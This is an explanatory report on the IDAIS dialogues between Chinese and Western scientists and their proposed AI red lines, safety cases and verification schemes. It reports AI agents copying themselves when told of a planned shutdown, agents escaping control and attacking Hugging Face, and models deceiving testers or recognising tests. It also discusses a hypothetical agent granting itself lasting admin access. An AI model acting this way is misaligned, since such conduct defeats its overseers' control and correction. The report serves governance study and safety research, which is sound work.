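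Not all of this secrecy is necessary. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations names the delegates to its digital economy talks, even though the talks are off the record. Talks on nuclear weapons are more sensitive, and some participants may attend only if nobody names them. Old papers would be easier to release. In the dialogue's first rounds, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged memos on how AI fails, which would show what each side believed before the talks could have influenced them.

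## The red lines agreed in Beijing in 2024

The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) also meet behind closed doors, but they publish a statement with the signatories' names after each meeting. Four of them started the series in 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

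FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, organised the first meeting. Its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), as partners. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts met on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and only some of them signed the statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. It came out on 31 October, the day before governments opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

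One of the 19 was Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the IAPS guide to such dialogues. He and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted the later meetings. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which fits the guide's advice that a convener should look neutral.

### What the scientists asked for near Oxford

The Oxford statement called on governments to require anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain level of capability to register it, even if it was an open-source copy or a modified version. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to undergo independent audits of their safety and information security.

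Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, along with predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions might be the most useful part, because a developer whose predictions keep failing does not understand its own system.

The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They wanted government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

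The Oxford signatories also called for "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, together with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Russell said that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The signatories did not list any red lines.

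The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In the English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese uses 将, which normally means "will". The Chinese also requires developers to obtain the regulator's approval, whereas the English only requires them to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction". These differences may just be the translator's choices, but they give the Chinese version a stronger warning and something closer to a licensing system.

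### Two days in Beijing

The Safe AI Forum held the second meeting at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, in partnership with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-funded developer of large models. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists spent the first day comparing research agendas and possible regulations, and ended it with a joint statement. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI.

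The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but do not name them or their ministries. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* interpreted their presence as "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". The officials probably did endorse the forum, because they would hardly have attended if their government disapproved. It is much less clear that they endorsed the outcomes, which included a proposal for international auditors to judge China's AI regulations.

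Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, counted 24 signatories, of whom 13 worked in China, ten in the West and one in Singapore. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister whom Brookings had approached in 2019, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, also signed. Four came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai); Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. The newsletter also mentions British government officials, but the published list contains none.

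The best-known Western signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who won a Nobel Prize later that year. The organisers list him among the participants, but *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit*, by Liang, dates that visit to July 2025, so he probably joined remotely or only added his name.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories called a "non-exhaustive list" and planned to extend. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a system that has one of these abilities crosses a line even if it never uses it. The line on power seeking forbids actions, and the line on weapons forbids an effect on what people can do. Testers can look for abilities before a system is released, but actions and effects may become visible only afterwards.

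**Autonomous replication or improvement.** The signatories ruled out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". If both are required, a system that copied itself to a new server on a user's orders, but without help, would cross the line. "Explicit" presumably means that a system cannot treat a general order, such as "finish the project", as permission to copy itself. But the signatories did not specify who must approve, so a system could become far more powerful without crossing the line if an employee of its developer approved every round of self-improvement. The ban also covers building new AI systems, but only those "of similar or greater abilities", so a large model may still train a small one.

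Under the red line on **power seeking**, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The word "unduly" limits the ban to excessive gains, since many useful systems gain a little power while working, for example when they rent computing time or get access to a file. The signatories gave no way to measure what is excessive. The line also covers only the system's own power, so it does not forbid helping a general or a company seize power. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose a separate line against helping anyone carry out mass surveillance or manipulation without consent, which they consider missing from the Beijing list. Yi Zeng, who led that paper, had signed the Beijing statement.

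**Assisting weapon development.** Under this red line, no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to "design" weapons of mass destruction, and none should breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The signatories did not specify a baseline for judging a "substantial" increase. A chatbot that explains the chemistry of nerve agents may greatly help a novice but add nothing to what a state laboratory knows. The result also depends on whether testers compare the chatbot with a search engine or with last year's chatbot. If they always use last year's, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous system without any single model crossing the line. The word "design" also leaves out other steps in building a weapon, such as obtaining nuclear material. For biological and chemical weapons, the reference to the conventions covers some of these steps, because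 those treaties also ban production and stockpiling.

**Cyberattacks.** A system crosses this line if it can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This seems to exclude a model that writes malicious code for a human hacker who chooses the target and launches the attack. Testers would have to decide how much a person can contribute before an attack stops being autonomous. They would also need a figure for "serious", because a loss that bankrupts a clinic might be minor for a bank. "Equivalent harm" covers non-financial damage, such as a hospital losing power. Because the line forbids an ability, it would also apply to a system built to defend networks if it could attack them just as well.

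**Deception.** The signatories also said that no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. This does not cover lies to ordinary users or a single misleading answer to a tester. It does not require intent, so a system that reliably looked safer in tests than it was in use would cross the line. This is the hardest of the five to check, because a system good at such deception would pass the test for it. Researchers have since tried to find out whether existing models cross this line and the others.

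### One AI agent, two verdicts

Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of its website during a week-long sale. The agent may rent extra servers within a fixed budget and manage the accounts that control them. On the second night the database crashes, and the agent has to wake an engineer to restart it. The agent then creates an administrator account for itself so that it can restart the database next time, and records this in the log. The site stays up and the agent stays within budget, but it still has the account when the sale ends.

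One reader sees no breach of the power-seeking line. This reader takes "unduly" to mean "more than the task requires", and the agent gained only as much power as the job needed, used tools its employer had given it, and hid nothing. The reader also notes that the line concerns actions taken *to* increase power, whereas the agent acted to keep the site running.

Another reader sees a clear breach, because the agent gave itself lasting control over a system without asking anyone and kept it after the reason for it had gone. This reader takes "unduly" to mean "without a person's consent". The agent's harmless purpose doesn't reassure this reader, because the usual worry about power-seeking AI is that extra access helps with almost any goal, including bad ones.

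The two readers agree on every fact, so more evidence would not settle their disagreement. Zeng and colleagues would probably side with the second reader, because they address power seeking by requiring human consent. But the first reader could reply that the retailer consented when it let the agent manage accounts. The power-seeking line, unlike the replication line, does not require "explicit" approval.

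A narrower rule could settle this case. For example, an agent might cross the line if, a day after finishing its task, it still has any access that no named person approved. Engineers could check that automatically, but the rule would miss an agent that gained influence by persuading its managers to rely on it for everything. Zeng and colleagues accept that any set of formal rules has grey areas, and give the example of an AI system that gains undue influence through social media while obeying every rule of the internet.

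### How to keep systems behind the lines

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or computing power. The Oxford signatories had mentioned only capability. Adding computing power is useful because regulators can measure it before anyone knows what a model will be able to do.

National regulators would then adopt similar rules, and international auditors would judge whether each country's were good enough. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets. This is the only proposal with a stated penalty. It is also the hardest to imagine being adopted, because Washington and Beijing would each have to let outsiders judge their laws and accept the penalty if they failed.

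A week later, Xue Lan offered a more modest model in an interview that AI Safety in China summarised. He suggested global rules, like those for civil aviation, for dangers that every country wants to avoid, such as loss of control. National governments could deal with the risks of everyday use.

Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, using "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These are very different standards. Testers may find a dangerous ability but can never rule one out, so if regulators accepted ordinary tests, many systems would pass that should not. A mathematical proof would be conclusive, but nobody knows how to write one for the behaviour of a large language model, so no frontier model would pass if regulators insisted on proof.

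The signatories also wanted researchers to turn the lines into practical tests before there was "a meaningful risk" of a system crossing them. To keep up with new models, they proposed automating some of the tests and investing in red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They called for exchanges of visiting researchers, and for new international institutions that would share AI's benefits widely while stopping the most dangerous technologies from spreading.

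The Beijing text gives governments only "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" and does not repeat the Oxford demand for immediate shutdown. It is therefore less clear than the earlier text about what should happen once a system has crossed a line.

The demand for a third of research budgets for safety reappeared, though some signatories asked for less when they spoke for themselves. Later that month Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, who had signed both statements, called for at least 10 or 15%, though he also said that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their research budgets on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin also asked for less than a third, according to AI Safety in China. The signatures therefore show support for the general direction of the statements, but not necessarily for every figure in them.

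### Who did not sign, and whom the lines bind

Nobody then working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or DeepSeek signed in Beijing. Lee met the scientists on the second day but is not listed as a signatory. The organisers mention Chinese officials but no American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part in the company talks in Geneva in 2023, but ByteDance had not. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next IDAIS statement, in Venice in September 2024.

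The scientists could not bind anyone to the red lines. Concordia AI pointed out that even Zhipu and ByteDance, whose leaders signed, were not committing themselves to any concrete safety measures. It still found the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of frontier AI. The dialogue may have changed their minds, but their signatures are weak evidence of that because signing required very little of them.

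Futurism also criticized the group's Venice statement as "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. Zeng and colleagues make a related criticism from inside the group, calling the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory connects them. They divide an AI catastrophe into a trigger, a failure and an escalation, and derive four lines of their own from ways to interrupt that sequence. This theory makes it easier to see what is missing from a list, but one of the new lines depends on the term "critical decisions" and another on technologies that do not benefit humanity, and Zeng and colleagues admit that both need better definitions.

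The signatories respond that they were advising governments, not legislating. Bengio told the Financial Times that "governments around the world should impose" these lines. Zeng and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that the list was only an initial step. The group took up enforcement at its next meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The text it agreed on there, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross lines like those from Beijing.

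This answers the complaint about authority better than the one about vagueness. A government that wanted to impose the lines in March 2024 would have had to decide for itself what "unduly" and "substantially" meant. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed, as speaking of "remarkable agreement" at the meeting. The loose wording probably made agreement easier, and many participants already took these dangers seriously.

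The list did give campaigners something to cite. Concordia AI recommended it as a model at the next global summit, in Seoul that May, according to AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on red lines quickly, according to RTHK's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' in open letter* (2025). The letter's creators wanted international bans on *uses* of AI that are too dangerous under any circumstances. Such bans are easier to legislate than most of the Beijing list, because a government can punish a forbidden use after the fact but would have to examine the model itself to enforce a ban on an ability.

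## The Venice, Shanghai and London statements

The Beijing signatories had agreed on what AI systems must never do, but had settled little about who would check compliance or how. IDAIS took up that problem at its third meeting, in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. The Berggruen Institute, which had also helped fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, hosted the meeting.

The scientists spent the first day on warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them on the second day, when the scientists presented their statement. Robinson also signed it.

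### Venice: safety as a public good

The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. The Oxford signatories had used the phrase in 2023, but the Venice group added a practical request that states "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition to build stronger systems. That would let American and Chinese researchers keep working together while their governments compete in other areas. The separation is hard to make cleanly, because a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful as well.

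IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. Under emergency preparedness agreements, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would agree on "tripwires" and on rules for registering models and reporting incidents. They would also write a joint contingency plan for severe cases. A safety assurance framework would govern what developers must show before releasing a powerful model. New research funds would pay for ways to verify safety claims by developers and, eventually, states.

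States were to prepare in this way regardless of how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive. This wording was useful for a group from two countries whose experts often disagree about the timing, as the Brookings talks showed.

### How the safety assurance framework would work

The signatories did not set out their framework as a procedure, but its parts fit together in roughly this order:

1. Experts agree on early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line.
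2. The developer tests its model regularly. A model below every threshold needs only limited testing.
3. If the model exceeds a threshold, the developer writes a safety case before releasing it. This is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, it also covers the company itself, including its staff's incentives and who answers for mistakes.
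4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records.
5. The developer takes this evidence to the authority in its own country. The state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
6. Monitoring continues after release. Automated checks establish whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and safely shut the model down if someone runs it in a setting that the case does not cover.
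7. An international body brings the national authorities together and helps them develop and audit their rules, so that each country can recognise the others' frameworks. Over time it also sets standards for verification.

For the red line on replication, a threshold might be that a model in a test can rent a server and install software on it without help. A developer whose model does this has not crossed the line, but can no longer rely on limited testing. Its safety case might argue that the model cannot reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and estimate the chance that this protection fails. Auditors would then try to break the protection. If the developer later let customers run the model on their own servers, the argument would no longer hold, and the automated check should stop the model.

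The framework partly resolves a difficulty in the Beijing text, which had accepted anything from ordinary tests to mathematical proof. The Venice signatories thought tests gave only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, and a safety case requires more than tests but less than proof. The standard is still loose, because scientists disagree widely about AI's dangers and a safety case that convinces some of them might appal others.

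The signatories seem to have hesitated over the definition. Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, printed a version that required the developer to show "a low probability of harm" in a transparent and explainable way. In that version, the new research funds would also grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development, while IDAIS's own text has "a significant fraction". If Noema printed an earlier draft, the signatories dropped the one-third figure, which had appeared in both previous statements.

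Market access is the main incentive. In Beijing, the scientists had proposed that countries with inadequate rules lose access to global markets. In Venice, they mentioned this penalty only as an example of how states might enforce standards on one another. A developer in a country that ignored the standards could not sell its models in countries that followed them, so it would have a commercial reason to lobby for better rules at home.

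This would work best against a small country that exports most of what it makes. It would work less well against the US and China, whose developers have enormous markets at home. To carry out the threat, other countries would also have to give up American or Chinese models. It would not affect models that a company uses only internally, or models that anyone can download.

The research funds were meant to make stronger agreements possible later. Governments and philanthropists from many countries would pay to develop methods of checking a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. States might then use the same methods to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories listed independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible tools, but did not claim that any was ready.

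Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders of IDAIS, said after the meeting that many governments, "including China", had used its statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, which quotes him, does not name a policy. One could test his claim by searching later Chinese rules for the framework's more distinctive terms, such as early-warning thresholds and safety cases. China also later formed CnAISDA, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the signatories had asked states to fund properly, but this is weaker evidence because China may have been following the earlier example of Britain and the US.

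### Shanghai: deception and verifiable red lines

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, alongside China's annual World AI Conference. The Safe AI Forum ran it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. It had a narrower focus than the Venice meeting, covering AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its designers did not intend.

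In Beijing the scientists had treated deception as an ability to forbid in advance, but in Shanghai they said that AI systems had already begun to deceive. They wrote that some existing systems showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they presented several cases. "Propensity" is the stronger claim, because a system might be able to mislead its testers but never do so unless somebody told it to.

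According to the organisers' page, they asked governments to require developers to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red teaming and monitoring before and after release. They asked the international community to establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with a body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked researchers to develop systems that are "safe by design", instead of adding safeguards to a finished model.

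The evidence of deception helps explain the word "verifiable". The Venice framework starts from the developer's own tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, those results are misleading even if the developer is honest, so somebody else needs a way to check. Governments also have reason to want verification, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to restrain its own companies if it suspects the other's are secretly crossing the same line.

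The Shanghai red lines were also meant to cover actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing lines banned abilities. An action can leave a trace, such as a copied file or a network log entry, so it is easier to prove to a rival than an ability, but only after it has happened.

The call for more tests is in some tension with the warning that models can undermine them. Monitoring after release helps a little, because a model in ordinary use has fewer signs that it is being tested. Safe-by-design systems would be a better answer, but in Shanghai they were a research direction, not something a regulator could demand.

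After the discussions, the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The officials were hearing similar warnings from within China. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI that April, told the conference that self-improving AI systems could escape control. If Chinese policy on loss of control changed afterwards, Zheng would be at least as plausible a cause as the foreign visitors.

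### Who signed

The group of signatories changed considerably from one meeting to the next. The table counts them by where they worked, using the lists on the organisers' page and in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

| Meeting | Signatories | Working in China | AI developers with a signatory on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | Beijing Academy of AI |
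| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI, Beijing Academy of AI |
| Venice, 2024 | 32 | 12 | Zhipu AI, Anthropic, Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | StepFun, RealAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory |

Only seven people signed all four statements: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave. The founders signed again in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Because the signatories changed so much, a change of subject between meetings does not show that the same people changed their minds.

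The choice of host seems to affect who signs. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second meeting, in Beijing, and three of its leaders signed that statement. Nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai, where staff of the two local hosts were well represented among the signatories. Nobody from Zhipu signed in Shanghai either, although its chief executive had signed in Beijing and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, in Venice. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are.

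Wei Kai and Hu Naying may have been the most useful newcomers in Shanghai. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and lead working groups in a national alliance of AI companies. They are probably closer to the people who write China's technical standards than most professors are. On the American side, Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, who advised Elon Musk's xAI, signed in Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the four statements.

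### London: attacks by people using AI

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, dealt with a different danger, attacks that people carry out with AI's help. The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had invited the scientists. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement in English and an official Chinese translation.

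The signatories argued that AI strengthens malicious groups by lowering the skill needed to do harm and increasing the harm a skilled attacker can do. They considered cyberattacks the most urgent case. Frontier systems could finish in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The signatories forecast that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They thought that some damage was now likely but that governments could still keep it from affecting whole societies.

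That forecast runs until about April 2027 and will be hard to score. "Certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" could mean shutting down a national power grid or just finding an unknown flaw in a browser. The forecast would look right if a small gang without an expert programmer used a commercial model to close a hospital. It might still be right without any such attack, because people don't use every capability they have and defenders might act in time.

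The proposals are more specific than those from earlier meetings. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability above which a model would be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" for this because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. During the delay, the developer would give the model to trusted defenders, who could fix the flaws it found before attackers could use it. For the most capable models, developers would also check users' identities and monitor for misuse.

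Delay matters most for open-weight models because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. That part of the plan would heavily burden Chinese developers, many of which publish their models' weights.

Governments would also build their own ability to test models for cyberattack skills, and share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another. In the longer run, they would replace old systems, rewrite code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and use formal verification to prove mathematically that software does what it should.

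The signatories thought biological misuse was following the same pattern more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Controlled studies had found that the systems helped people write better virology protocols than they could with the internet alone. Producing a dangerous virus takes much more than a good protocol, however, and the evidence from real laboratories was more limited. As of mid-2025, the systems could assist non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

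For models that a company keeps on its own servers, the signatories recommended stronger training to refuse dangerous requests, and checks on who is asking. For open-weight models, they recommended filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they admitted that this would only slow its spread. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, coordinated between countries. Without coordination, a buyer turned away by one country's suppliers can try another's.

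The English and Chinese versions again differ on what is at stake, which is "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. This is probably a translation error, since large numbers are easy to get wrong between the two languages, and the signatories did not derive either figure. A more important difference is in a footnote, where the English version defines non-state actors as non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a state might count under the English definition but not the Chinese one, and the two governments would have to settle that before they could act together against such groups.

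### Why the subject moved to misuse

Earlier IDAIS statements had also addressed misuse. As CHAI records, the Oxford signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and two of the Beijing red lines concerned weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control had been the main subject in Shanghai, but in London it appeared only in the closing lines, among the "broader set of risks ahead".

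The reason the signatories give is that cyberattacks had become the most immediate danger. Their measures also fill a gap in the Beijing list, whose line on cyberattacks does not seem to cover a model that only helps a human attacker.

Politics probably helped as well, because American and Chinese officials can both oppose terrorists and criminals without admitting that their own AI programmes are dangerous. Biosecurity experts from the two countries had taken the same approach two months earlier. In their *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for more cooperation against misuse of biotechnology by non-state actors.

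The London statement asked states to recognise a "common threat" and said the US and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The Venice statement had not named any country.

The London text does not mention red lines or call for states to verify one another's conduct. Each leading country would test AI models for itself. The text is also limited to non-state actors, so neither government has to discuss cyberattacks by states. These omissions make the London proposals easier to accept and carry out than the Venice ones. But the proposals are less useful against a system that acts on its own, because the identity checks that stop criminals from using a model do not prevent the model itself from misbehaving.

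One of the most prominent AI cyberattacks of the following months came from AI agents that had escaped control, rather than from criminals as the London group had forecast. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Loss of control was back on the political agenda within six months. That September, a group of national leaders cited the attack when they called for international oversight, as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports.

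### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

While IDAIS was turning to misuse, a much larger group had taken up its earlier idea of red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. By July 2026 they reported more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations on the campaign's website.

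All four founders of IDAIS signed the call, as did Hinton and Mary Robinson. The call also had signatories from companies whose staff had mostly not signed the IDAIS statements. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists many more of their colleagues. They signed as individuals, and none of the three companies is among the organisations that signed.

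Several Chinese institutions signed the call as organisations: Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), the Beijing Academy of AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are not among them. The Chinese individuals who signed include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng, Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Most of these individuals had already signed an IDAIS statement. The call therefore shows that Chinese institutions were willing to back red lines publicly, but not that the idea had spread far beyond those IDAIS had already reached.

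The campaign does not endorse specific red lines, which makes it easier to sign than the Beijing statement. Its organisers give examples of forbidden uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, and of forbidden behaviours. They credit the example on self-replication to Chinese and American scientists. Their version requires only explicit human authorisation for self-replication, whereas the Beijing text also required human assistance.

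To enforce the red lines, the organisers want a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They also suggest how governments could meet the deadline. States would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 and define them further at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, either states would start a resolution in the UN General Assembly inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch treaty negotiations themselves.

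The early steps did not go as planned. In Delhi, representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026). In Geneva, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for worldwide controls on AI. Yoshua Bengio, by then a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, repeated much of the Shanghai warning, telling delegates that frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. But the next such meeting will not take place until May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*), five months after the campaign's deadline.

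Political support grew in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Two weeks later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 leaders. They wanted mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

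That proposal closely resembles the Venice framework, which also includes thresholds and an international body. The leaders may have got the idea elsewhere, since plans for an IAEA for AI were common by then and Stubb favours one. The proposal is the closest governments have come to what the campaign wanted, though it falls well short. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. It does not open treaty negotiations either. Neither the US nor China signed, though Stubb hopes both will join.

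At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The campaign's deadline was then five weeks away, so states could meet his timetable and still miss that deadline by almost a year.

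## Whether AI systems have crossed the Beijing red lines

The Beijing signatories wanted practical tests of their red lines before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross one. By October 2026 it was too late for that, because systems in laboratories had copied themselves without permission and AI agents had attacked a real company that nobody told them to attack, both of which cross the lines if they are read literally. There is no good evidence that a system has made itself or a successor much more capable without human approval. The wording of the lines on weapons, deception and power seeking leaves open whether any system has crossed them.

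### Replication: crossed as worded, in the laboratory

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to claim that AI systems had crossed a red line, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They built agents on two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to replicate itself on the machine it was running on, then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten, and neither ever refused.

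The group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested more models, 32 in total, on a harder task. Each agent had to copy itself to a second machine that lacked some of the necessary software. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in 70% of trials. One of the eleven was small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer.

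OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found little risk of self-replication in their own models. Pan and colleagues reply that the companies tested the steps separately and asked each system to install a smaller model instead of itself. The researchers also suspect that the companies' agents were too poorly designed to reveal what the models could do.

The Fudan studies are good evidence that the models can copy themselves, but weaker evidence that they crossed the Beijing line, which forbids copying "without explicit human approval and assistance". The researchers ordered the copying. They also stored the model's weights where the agent could find them and, in the second study, gave it the login for a suitable machine. Nobody tried to stop it. A system escaping from a company would have to find or pay for computers, and would have to steal its own weights if the company kept them secret. The group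 tested only downloadable models, because a copied agent that relies on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI switches them off. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most closely guarded models.

Ten trials are also too few to compare models, since five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. But one success is enough to prove that a model has the ability the red line forbids.

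Pan and colleagues also describe runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being asked, which is closer to what the line forbids. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested such unprompted copying more systematically. Its agents ran an online service and had to keep the queue of requests short, under instructions that did not mention copying. Most of the agents copied themselves, but this is hardly alarming, because engineers normally handle heavy traffic by starting more copies of a service.

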